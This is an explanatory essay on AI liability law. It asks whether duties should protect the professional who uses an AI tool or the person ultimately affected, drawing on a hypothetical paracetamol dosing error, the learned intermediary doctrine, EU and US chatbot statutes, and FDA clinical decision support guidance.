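# Should AI Safety Duties Protect the Direct User or the Person Finally Affected?

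## Direct users, professionals and affected persons: how a rule chooses whom to protect

Legal duties concerning artificial intelligence (AI) bind the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Some require a warning, others a notice that a machine is answering, and others a human check before a decision takes effect. Often they protect the person who operates the system. This works well enough when a consumer asks a chatbot about their own health, because the direct user is also the person who may be harmed. But much AI output affects someone else, as when a clinician uses it to treat a patient or a teacher uses it to mark a pupil. Lawmakers then have to choose between protecting the direct user and protecting the person affected, and in the European Union and the United States their choice varies from one statute to the next.

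### One wrong dose

A parent asks a clinic how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a 12 kg child with a fever, and a nurse asks an AI tool to draft the reply. bpacnz, which publishes guidance for prescribers in New Zealand, recommends 15 mg per kilogram every four to six hours, up to 60 mg per kilogram a day. For this child, that is 180 mg a dose and at most 720 mg a day. The draft gives the dose as 1,800 mg, ten times the correct amount, and the nurse sends it.

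The case is invented, but clinics do use such tools. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. Most used simulated or anonymised messages. The live trials ran mainly in the message inbox of Epic, an electronic health records supplier, and often used OpenAI's GPT-4 with the hospital's own adjustments.

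A single dose of 150 mg per kilogram is two and a half times the daily maximum. *Therapeutic misadventure with paracetamol in children* associates a single dose of that size with toxicity. An English hospital guideline, BSUH's *Management of paracetamol overdose using SNAP protocol* (2023), treats anything above 150 mg per kilogram as significant in a child under six, so the dose in the message is exactly at the threshold. Perth Children's Hospital's *Poisoning* puts the usual threshold for liver injury higher, at around 200 mg per kilogram, and describes life-threatening liver failure as rare. One dose might therefore cause no lasting damage, but a parent who follows the message and gives a second dose four hours later has given 300 mg per kilogram. According to the Perth guideline, the antidote prevents nearly all liver injury if the child gets it within eight hours, so much depends on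 how soon somebody notices the error, and the only people able to notice it may be those at home.

Tenfold errors of this kind happen without AI. *Be Careful, Mom and Doc* (Hon and Leung, 2009) describes a five-month-old in Hong Kong whose mother overlooked the decimal point on a label and three times gave 15 mL of paracetamol instead of 1.5 mL. The infant's liver enzymes rose to about five times the normal limit before treatment brought them down, and the child recovered.

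The nurse's message involves several parties. The *developer* is the company that builds the tool or sells it under its own name; the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, calls it the "provider". The clinic is the *deployer*, the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. The nurse is the *direct user*, who operates the system and sees its output first, and also a *professional intermediary*, a trained person who uses the output in serving or judging someone else. The child is the *affected person*, whose health the output can affect though the child never uses the system. The parent acts for the child and has not seen the tool. In a one-person practice, the clinician would be both deployer and direct user.

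Writers on AI law use different terms for these roles. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the deployer as whoever uses a system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls that party the "user" and reserves "deployer" for a business that adapts a model for a particular purpose. At the far end of the chain it places a "recipient", who experiences the AI's action without taking part in it. *Appendix A* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes end users, who interact with the system, from affected individuals, who "do not necessarily interact" with it.

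### Four questions that any rule answers

A statute that mentions "users" has not yet told anyone whom it protects. Four separate questions settle that:

- What triggers the rule? The *trigger* is the fact that brings it into play, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a decision about a person.
- Who must act?
- Whom does the duty protect?
- Who can enforce it?

Direct users, professionals and affected persons should be distinguished because laws use the word "user" for different people. In the AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, a "user" was an organisation that put someone else's AI system into operation. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, a critique for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this confusing and suggested "deployers". Edwards also objected that the proposal gave ordinary people affected by a system no rights, and no way to complain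 when a system infringed their rights under other laws. In American laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, the "user" is the person chatting. California's statute requires that this person be given a notice, and lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*). New York requires a similar notice, at times set out in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025). The attorney general enforces the New York law and can seek up to $15,000 a day under *Section 1703* (New York State Senate), but the user has no right to sue under it (National Law Review, *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*).

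| Text | Who the "user" is | Trigger | Who must act | Whom it protects | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | The organisation operating the system | Sale or use of an AI system, with most duties on listed high-risk ones | Mainly the provider; the "user" in a limited role | People whose safety or rights the system bears on | Public authorities |
| California companion chatbot law (AI notice) | The person chatting | A chatbot that a reasonable person would take for a human | The platform's operator | The person chatting | Anyone injured by a violation |
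| New York companion law (AI notice) | The person chatting | The start of a conversation, then every three hours | The operator | The person chatting | The attorney general |

The European proposal and the Californian law use the same word but differ on all four questions. The two American laws agree on who must act and whom the duty protects, but differ on the trigger and on enforcement. The difference in enforcement probably matters most to someone who never received the notice. California's law also shows that a law can create a duty to one group and let a wider group enforce it. The notice goes to the user, but the right to sue belongs to "a person who suffers injury in fact", which is not limited to users.

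Computer Weekly reported in 2022 that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the draft AI Act to recognise "affected persons" as actors distinct from providers and users. The final law replaced "user" with "deployer", and the EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists affected persons in the Union among those to whom the law applies. Article 3 defines nearly seventy terms, but "affected person" is not one of them. Anyone may now lodge a complaint, with or without a personal stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, which adds that the Act's rights are limited compared with those in other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

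None of these chatbot notices would have helped the 12 kg child. The parent had contact only with a nurse, and California's law excludes bots used only for a business's operations or productivity, which on a natural reading covers the nurse's drafting tool. If the tool had sent the message itself, the overdose would have been the same, but the parent would have been dealing with an AI system, perhaps without knowing it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The user of a standalone chatbot is also the person affected, but when an agent sends an email, the person affected is someone else.

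### Why protect the direct user, and why that may not be enough

The argument for protecting the direct user starts from the developer's ability to reach them. The developer has a contract with the clinic, and the nurse has a login and a screen on which a warning can appear. The developer has no such connection to the parent. The AI Act relies on the same route, because its "instructions for use" are information from the provider to the deployer. A clinic can also train its nurses, who can understand and use a warning that a model sometimes misplaces a zero in weight-based doses, as few parents could.

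Professionals also know things that no developer can know. bpacnz asks health professionals to check which strength of liquid paracetamol a family has at home, 120 mg or 250 mg per 5 mL. The correct 180 mg dose is 7.5 mL of the weaker liquid or 3.6 mL of the stronger, and a software company could not tell the parent in a general notice which volume to measure out. Notifying everyone affected is also difficult. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes identifying and notifying all affected parties as a considerable engineering and governance problem in itself when a company's agents have access to many tools.

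These are good reasons, and they explain why lawmakers often accept an *intermediary exemption*, a rule that removes or lightens a duty because a professional stands between the system and the affected person. But they assume that the information reaches the professional. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why it may not: companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; they may not realise that they have created a risk; and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers work together. Not every direct user is well equipped, either. NIST's end users range from AI experts to people using such technology for the first time, and a nurse with twenty years on a children's ward may be new to language models.

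The affected person, by contrast, often cannot see the system, refuse it or correct it. The parent receives the dose under a nurse's name, and so has much less reason to question 36 mL of syrup for a toddler than if the figure had come from a chatbot. A parent who does not know of the tool cannot ask the clinic to do without it, and cannot correct a wrong weight in a record that only the tool and the nurse have read. If nobody catches the error, it is the child who is injured. Edwards adds that experience with the GDPR had shown that individuals who complain matter as much to enforcement as regulators once a system is in use, so a law that gives them no role loses some of its best informants.

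The parent does not necessarily need a notice about AI. "An AI system helped to write this message" would not reveal that the dose was ten times too high, and it would leave the checking to the person least able to do it. At best it might send a doubtful parent to the pharmacist, whom bpacnz already recommends for a second check of doses. In response to the Hong Kong case, Hon and Leung advised doctors to prescribe less, because a two-day supply of 9 mL would have made a 15 mL dose virtually impossible. That measure protects the infant without informing anybody. So a professional or a manufacturer can carry out a duty that is owed to the affected person.

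The two sides disagree more about fact than about values. They dispute whether the professional in the middle stops errors before they reach anyone else.

### When a duty to the professional can stand in

The following sections hold each rule against a test of their own, which is not a statute's or a court's. A duty owed to the professional can replace one owed to the affected person only if the professional

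- (a) receives the needed information,
- (b) has the time and skill to judge the output,
- (c) really decides, and
- (d) answers to the affected person.

The information in condition (a) covers what data the tool lacked as well as how it tends to fail. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined a hospital setting where the model drafting replies to patients had access to medication data but not to clinic notes. It found weaknesses in how 56 of 139 draft replies to general messages delivered information. A nurse who does not know that the model lacked the notes cannot know which facts to add.

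Any nurse has the skill to check the dose in the paracetamol message, which only requires multiplying 12 by 15, but may not have the time. The scoping review reports that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them before sending, and did not consistently save time. The editing is mildly reassuring, because people who edit a text have usually read it. But a nurse can soften a greeting and add a line about fluids without recalculating the dose, and a count of edits will not show whether the nurse checked it.

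Condition (c) concerns *human review*, in which a person able to change or reject an output examines its substance. Reed and colleagues warn that people who formally make the final decision may come to rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. A clinic that measures nurses by how many drafts they send each hour pushes them to do this, whatever its written policy.

Reed and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. Those four requirements correspond closely to conditions (a) to (c), which concern whether a reviewer can catch an error, while condition (d) concerns what happens when the reviewer misses it. A nurse has professional duties to the patient as well as to the clinic, and a parent who knows who sent the message knows whom to hold to account. But a recruiter who relies on an AI ranking of job applicants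 works for the employer, and rejected applicants are nobody's clients, even if the recruiter is well trained and has plenty of time.

The substitution fails if any of the four conditions is not met. One bad message does not prove failure, because a nurse with good information, enough time, real authority and a duty to the patient will still miss a zero now and then. The test is whether lawmakers had good grounds to rely on the nurse in the first place. Where they did not, the law must give the affected person some protection that does not pass through the professional, such as a notice, a way to have an error corrected, or a claim for compensation after an injury. This does not require the developer to write to every parent.

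## Warning the doctor in place of the patient: the learned intermediary rule

American law has long let some companies warn a professional instead of the person at risk. Under the *learned intermediary rule*, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes it. If the doctor receives a proper warning and says nothing to the patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but has none against the maker for failing to warn the patient directly. The rule is part of tort law, which governs compensation for injury and is mostly developed by state courts, so its details differ from state to state. Judges have argued over the rule for decades and have made exceptions for situations where they don't trust the professional to be the intermediary.

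### A case the drug maker lost

According to Reed Smith (1998), a law firm that defends drug and device makers, a New York court first stated the rule in 1948, in *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*. The rule's name comes from a later case that the drug maker lost, *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), which later courts usually cite as a 1966 decision. Maxine Cornish took chloroquine, a common arthritis drug, every day from November 1958 to December 1962, and permanently lost much of her sight. The drug destroys cells in the retina in a small share of patients, and nobody could predict which ones. A British journal described the condition in October 1959. Sterling Drug added it to a product card in 1960 but did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. A jury awarded her $110,000, later reduced to $80,000, and the Eighth Circuit,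 a federal appeal court, upheld the judgment.

Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn of such a rare reaction. Courts had accepted that argument for products sold over the counter, partly because a label addressed to allergic people does not help buyers who do not know they are allergic. The Eighth Circuit replied that a prescription drug is different, because the doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". The doctor's presence usually limits the maker's duty, but here it was a reason to impose one, because a doctor who knows the early symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially one that develops slowly.

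Of the four conditions for letting a duty to the professional replace a duty to the person affected, only (a), that the professional has the needed information, was not met here. Cornish's doctors had the skill and made the decision, but Sterling had not warned them effectively. The court thought a jury could find that doctors do not regularly consult product cards and might never notice a change in one.

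### What the maker owes and what the patient must prove

The clearest modern statement of the rule is by Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a unanimous opinion of the California Supreme Court. It works in this order:

1. The maker must warn physicians of any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical community does not already know. It need not mention speculative risks.
2. Once it has done so, it has met its duty to the patient, and it need not check that the warning travelled any further.
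3. The physician must then tell the patient whatever is material to the choice of treatment. A physician who fails to do this answers to the patient, and the maker does not.
4. If the maker did not warn the physician adequately, the patient can sue the maker. In negligence, the patient must show that a reasonably prudent maker would have known of the risk and warned of it. In strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, it is enough that the risk was known or knowable from the best science of the time.
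5. The patient must also prove causation: that the product can cause such an injury, that it did so in this patient, and that a proper warning would have prevented it.

The maker therefore always owes its duty of care to the patient, but it must deliver the warning to the doctor. Michelle Himes argued that a maker that fails to warn the doctor must warn the patient directly. The court rejected this argument because a patient cannot evaluate highly technical information and might turn down treatment she needs.

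Most of the dispute in *Himes* concerned the last step. Himes had received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression and said it left her with brain damage and permanent memory loss. For its motion, Somatics, the device's maker, accepted that it had not warned her physician adequately, so condition (a) had failed. It argued that she should still lose because the physician testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The trial court agreed.

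The California Supreme Court also lets a patient succeed by proving that the physician would have given her the stronger warning, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment even if the physician still recommended it. Other courts are stricter. In *Salinero v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), a federal appeals court applying Florida law required proof that the treating physician would not have used the product at all. A doctor, who has reason to defend the original choice, can then end the patient's case with one sentence of testimony. California's version seems the better reading of condition (c), because the patient ultimately decides on treatment.

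Himes still had to prove that the device caused her injuries. Somatics said that the physician had never read any of the material it sent him. The court did not decide whether a maker escapes liability when the doctor would not have read a better warning either, a question that matters a good deal for software.

### How far the rule has spread, and why

The law firm Reed Smith now finds support for the rule in all fifty states, including 37 where it comes from the state's highest court or a statute. Courts have extended the rule from drugs to medical devices and vaccines, and many also use it to protect pharmacists. The firm publishes these surveys to help defence lawyers and counts some weak legal authority, but Washington's highest court agreed in 2022 that every state had adopted the rule in some form.

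*West v. Searle* (1991), an Arkansas decision that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes in a court filing, gives the usual reasons for the rule. The patient relies on the doctor's independent decision that the drug is suitable, makers often cannot reach each patient, and direct warnings would interfere with the relationship between doctor and patient. Other courts add that only the physician can fit a general warning to one person's history, and that patients who read a list of scores of side effects may refuse a drug they need. Reed Smith adds that a maker's leaflet could contradict a doctor's sound advice about off-label uses, which are uses the drug's approval does not cover, because regulators restrict what the maker may say about them. By one estimate, between 21 and 50 per cent of American prescriptions are off-label, and the practice is especially common with children.

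The argument from impossibility has weakened the most. In 1967 a drug company had no list of its patients, but a company whose software drafts messages in a patient portal could add a line to each message if the clinic agreed. The argument from individual judgement is much stronger, but it assumes that somebody exercises that judgement.

Courts do not drop the assumption just because a doctor was careless. In *Swayze v. McNeil Laboratories* (1987), a federal appeal court was asked to set the rule aside because physicians were neglecting their duties. It refused, holding that the physicians' responsibility could not be "shunted onto, or shared with, drug manufacturers". Under the four-part test, a single lapse is also not enough to defeat the assumption.

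### When judges require a warning to the patient

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Under section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a drug or medical device is defective if the maker does not give reasonable warnings to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The maker must warn the patient directly when it "knows or has reason to know" that providers will not be in that position. The duty to warn patients therefore depends on what the maker could foresee about how professionals work.

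The mass immunisation exception grew out of vaccine cases. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine with no doctor present. About two weeks later Anita developed polio, which paralysed her from the waist down. The nurse had read the warning in the package, but the clinic's nurses did not usually pass it on, and Anita's mother was not warned. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Wisdom, 1974), the federal Fifth Circuit held that Wyeth should have warned the parents or made sure that the health department did. The jury had found that the vaccine caused the illness, although Wyeth's experts blamed a strain already circulating in the county.

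Condition (a) was met in *Reyes*, because the nurse received and read the warning. Condition (c) failed because nobody weighed the risk for this particular child. The time that (b) requires was also missing, because such clinics worked as what the court called an "assembly line". The Fifth Circuit followed *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), which the LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* summarises. Wyeth objected that in *Reyes* it had not helped run the clinic and had not known how the clinic would give the vaccine. But its own expert witness testified that the whole industry knew most children received the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics.

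Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho's contraceptive pills in 1973. Three years later, a stroke destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The label and booklet she received mentioned abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, and the booklet mentioned the brain, but neither contained the word "stroke". The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned the gynaecologist but not MacDonald. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Abrams, 1985), the highest court in Massachusetts restored the jury's verdict in her favour.

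The court reasoned that a healthy woman choosing a contraceptive largely makes the decision herself, while the doctor plays a fairly passive part and sees her once a year. Federal rules already required written information for users, so Ortho could reach them. Condition (c) failed, even though the doctor was fully informed and competent, because the decision was largely the patient's. The yearly visit also left little time for questions, which bears on (b). Ortho could not rely on its compliance with the federal labelling rules, since a jury could still find the wording too weak. A dissenting judge pointed out that almost every other court had kept the ordinary rule for the pill.

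Wyeth promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines. The women who sued said the advertisements praised its convenience but mentioned no dangers, such as pain and scarring from its removal. The majority of New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (O'Hern, 1999) that a maker which advertises a drug to patients must also warn them. A maker that follows the federal rules on advertising is presumed to have warned adequately, though a patient can rebut this presumption.

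*Perez* is hard to explain by the four conditions, because none of them clearly failed. Advertising can weaken (c), since patients may arrive having already chosen the drug, but someone still had to examine the patient and perform a minor operation. The court relied more on the company's own conduct, reasoning that a company that advertises a drug to patients can also warn them of its risks. That is a separate ground for a direct duty, and it would apply even where the professional does everything right. Other courts were slow to accept it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), another firm that defends manufacturers, still described *Perez* as the only ruling of its kind.

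In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), West Virginia's highest court declined to adopt the rule. It reasoned that drug companies now market directly to patients and can warn them directly too, and that patients no longer leave the choice of drug to their doctors. The court thus doubted that condition (c) of the test holds for modern prescribing in general, but it did not find that a particular doctor had failed to decide. The legislature reversed the result by statute in 2016. A patient who claims that a warning was inadequate must now prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers in a position to reduce the risk.

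### Intermediaries outside medicine

The learned intermediary rule covers prescription products, so it does not extend to teachers, recruiters or paralegals. A wider rule, often called the *sophisticated intermediary* rule, can apply to other goods. It comes from section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, especially comment n, which addresses when a supplier may rely on a buyer or other middleman to warn the people who will use a dangerous product. The court in *MacDonald* noted that this reliance must be reasonable.

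California's leading case is *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). Special Electric supplied crocidolite, an especially dangerous form of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, and a man who had handled Johns-Manville's pipes developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to users further down the chain by relying on its buyer to warn them. The supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer, and must either have warned the buyer adequately or have known that the buyer was, or should have been, aware of the specific danger. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and how feasible it is to warn users directly. Special Electric had not established the defence.

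With a prescription drug, the law assumes that relying on the doctor is reasonable unless the patient shows otherwise, whereas a supplier of other goods must prove that relying on an intermediary was reasonable. The wider rule is therefore closer to the four-part test, and it would be a better model than the medical rule for AI tools in offices and schools. But section 388 concerns physical harm from goods. Applicants whom an employer rejects because of an AI ranking have not been physically harmed, so neither rule affects whether they have a claim.

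### Warnings and design are separate claims

Both rules limit claims about warnings and do not generally protect a maker whose product is badly designed or made. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to give prescription drugs blanket immunity from design and manufacturing claims in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), and it repeated the point in *Perez*.

The professional does affect design law, though less directly. Under section 6(c) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a drug or device is defective in design only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. This makes such claims very hard to win. Some courts also ask whether a product was as safe as its users expected. In *Cavanaugh v. Stryker* (2020), a Florida appeals court held that, for a complex medical product, the jury must consider the health professional's expectations,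 not the patient's.

The distinction matters for AI because a developer can often build in a safeguard instead of printing a caution. The paracetamol dose in the nurse's draft was more than the child should have in a whole day. Software could detect that with one multiplication and block the draft. If a developer left out such a simple check, a warning to the nurse should not by itself make the design reasonable.

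### AI behind the clinician and AI in place of one

No court appears to have applied the learned intermediary rule to an AI tool yet. The fullest recent analysis, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026), cites no such decision, and neither do the defence lawyers who have written on the subject.

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that works behind a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record, from AI that advises patients directly. When a chatbot advises the patient, no clinician stands between the maker and the patient, so the reason for the rule disappears. Courts have consistently held that a maker then owes its duty directly to the patient, although it remains unsettled whether a chatbot's developer would face strict liability, negligence or something else. The defence side seems to accept this. Lanphear, a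 Reed Smith lawyer writing about AI health tools for consumers, lists the defences open to developers, including disclaimers, misuse and lack of causation, but not the learned intermediary rule. Utah is testing an arrangement between these two kinds of AI, in which the platform Doctronic renews certain prescriptions.

Where the AI works behind a clinician, Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect the developer from warning claims. Suppose a court extended the rule to the nurse's drafting tool, and the developer had plainly told the clinic, somewhere nurses would see it, that the model sometimes misplaces a decimal point in weight-based doses. The family would then have no warning claim against the developer and would have to sue the clinic instead. A sentence in the terms of service saying that outputs may contain errors would probably not be enough. The jury in Cornish could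 give little weight to product cards that doctors seldom consulted, and the jury in MacDonald found that "blood clotting" did not convey "stroke".

If the developer's warning was inadequate, the family would still have to show that a better one would have changed the outcome. The method of proof that *Himes* allowed does not help them much, because it depends on a patient who would have declined a treatment, and nobody had asked the parent to accept or refuse a drafting tool. So their case would depend on whether a properly warned nurse would have recalculated the dose.

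Some writers think the rule does not suit generative AI at all. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that it assumes a clinician who can judge the product better than anyone else in the chain. A language model can support a false recommendation with fluent reasoning and invented references, and Xu argues that a busy clinician is less able to detect this than the developer. In Xu's example, a model recommends several times the proper dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for a 7 kg infant and cites a dosing table that does not exist. *Beyond Automation* calls the rule a useful analogy that becomes strained when a clinician cannot realistically verify what the system did.

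Opacity alone does not settle whether a warning to the professional is enough. Cornish's doctors could not have told which patients chloroquine would harm either, but they needed a list of symptoms to watch for. Similarly, a clinician can check a gentamicin dose against a hospital formulary without understanding the model that proposed it. Xu's objection is much stronger where no independent check exists, or where checking takes longer than the clinician has. A warning that any output might be wrong in any way gives a professional nothing particular to look for, so it satisfies condition (a) only formally.

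Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) makes the defence bar's case for keeping the rule. It advises drug makers to go on relying on the rule when doctors use AI, and suggests that AI may even strengthen it, because the rule assumes that doctors know more than patients and a good tool adds to what a doctor knows. That argument is fair as long as the doctor makes the decisions. The firm also asks whether an AI system that replaces the doctor could itself be a learned intermediary. Treating it as one would be a mistake under condition (d). The rule is tolerable because a patient whose doctor withholds a warning can sue the doctor. An AI system has no licence to lose and cannot be sued. The drug maker would keep its protection, but unless the developer took over the doctor's liability, nobody would owe the patient an explanation of the drug's risks or answer for the advice.

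For Etkin and Joralemon, the more urgent consequence is that a doctor may soon be negligent for failing to ask whether a patient has followed a chatbot's advice. They base this on ordinary malpractice law, which holds doctors to the standard of a reasonably prudent physician. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. Hospital standards already require clinicians to ask what a patient is taking, but not which prescribed drugs the patient has stopped on a chatbot's advice. Few patients seem to volunteer this. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29 per cent said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. Etkin and Joralemon propose one extra question at intake, which would bring a professional back into the chain, but only after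 the patient has had the advice and may have acted on it.

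## Medical software for clinicians and for patients

Tort law applies after an injury, but medical device law applies earlier, because a manufacturer must show that a device is safe enough to sell and must report serious problems afterwards. In the United States, whether that law covers software can depend on who receives its advice. A program that recommends a treatment to a patient is a medical device, but one that gives a clinician the same recommendation may not be, because Congress expects the clinician to check it. European device law has no such exemption for software that advises professionals.

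### The American exclusion

Congress created the exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and it now stands in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers some "clinical decision support" software, meaning programs that help people make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, explains its reading of the section in a guidance document. The guidance does not bind anyone, but developers plan their products around it. The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected one on 29 January, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. To escape the definition of a device, software must meet four criteria:

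1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

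The third criterion mentions only professionals, so the FDA treats software that advises patients or caregivers as a device. One of the agency's examples is a program that works out which class of over-the-counter allergy drug would suit a patient best. The program can escape regulation if it gives its recommendations to a clinician, but it would be a device if it gave them to the patient, who can buy the drugs without seeing a clinician. The reason, reflected in the fourth criterion, is that a clinician can check the recommendations against the guideline and the patient's history, and Congress was willing to let that check replace the FDA's. Courts gave much the same reason for letting drug makers warn the doctor instead of the patient.

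"Professional" here covers anyone whom a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies to administer health care, including registered nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists. The nurse in the paracetamol case therefore counts, but an unlicensed receptionist who answers the clinic's messages would not. A licence also helps with condition (d) of the four-part test, since a nurse who harms a patient through carelessness can lose it.

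The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring an excluded software function back under device law by formal order after finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The rules for patient software protect people less than they appear to. According to the FDA's page for its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. Under some of those policies, the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules against products it considers low-risk. A parent may therefore use an app that is legally a medical device but that no regulator has examined.

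### What the clinician must be able to check

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician the product's purpose, including its intended users and patients; the information it needs as input; a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm; and facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. Developers may use another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for the software's recommendations just as well. The agency also advises developers to put the most important information first, because a clinician given too much detail will not review much of it.

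This is close to condition (a) of the four-part test. The requirement to flag missing data would have helped in the hospital setting where a model drafted replies to patients without access to their clinic notes, because a nurse who saw "no clinic notes available" above a draft would have known what to look up.

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency also believes that urgency worsens *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A program that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, even though only clinicians hear the alarm.

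The urgency bar protects patients in emergencies but does not address reviews hurried by workload. A question about a child's fever may safely wait an hour, so the decision is probably not time-critical. But a nurse with sixty such questions to answer before the end of a shift may have less time for each than an emergency doctor has for a stroke alert. Condition (b) concerns the time the professional actually has, while the FDA's criterion depends only on the kind of decision the software supports.

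### Which side of the line a program falls on

The third criterion also excludes software that replaces or directs a clinician's judgement. In the FDA's reading, a program that lists treatment options supports judgement, while one that gives a single specific answer directs it and is a device. Under the 2026 guidance, however, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA will exercise *enforcement discretion*. The program remains a device in law, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The FDA can withdraw this policy without an act of Congress.

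Many examples in the guidance differ in only one or two respects. In the first three rows below, the programs in the middle column fall under enforcement discretion. In the last two, they are not devices.

| Task | Free of device rules in practice | Regulated device | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart attacks and similar events | Estimates future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
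| Recommending an antibiotic | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Choosing a care pathway for back pain | Chronic low back pain | Acute pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Following blood sugar | Lists next steps from laboratory results and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes | Checks a continuous monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar | Type of data and urgency |
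| Ranking approved treatments using a database of clinical studies | Cancer drugs, with full study reports and the studies that best match the patient | Depression treatments, without the full reports or the best-matching studies | Whether the clinician can check the basis |

The last row shows what the fourth criterion requires. Both programs rank approved treatments for a clinician who has enough time and training. The depression program is a device because its user would have to accept the ranking without being able to check it. The criterion gives developers a useful incentive to show more of the evidence, since doing so can let them avoid regulation.

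None of these pairs differs only in who receives the advice. The closest case is an insulin calculator that works out a diabetic patient's dose before a meal. It is a device both because the patient is not a health care professional and because the decision is urgent.

### Two objections to the guidance

Critics objected that the FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, went beyond the statute. The four criteria don't mention urgency or require more than one option, but the agency read both limits into the phrase about "supporting or providing recommendations". It also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. In April 2024 Senator Bill Cassidy complained that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

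The FDA conceded part of this in 2026. It accepted single recommendations where only one is appropriate, as well as some risk scores, and moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency regulates urgent software just as before and still has not explained when a decision is "time-critical". The move still makes legal sense, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but a person without time to review it cannot review it independently. The text of 6 January still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, as the National Law Review noticed, and the corrected version removed the reference.

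FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) adds that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

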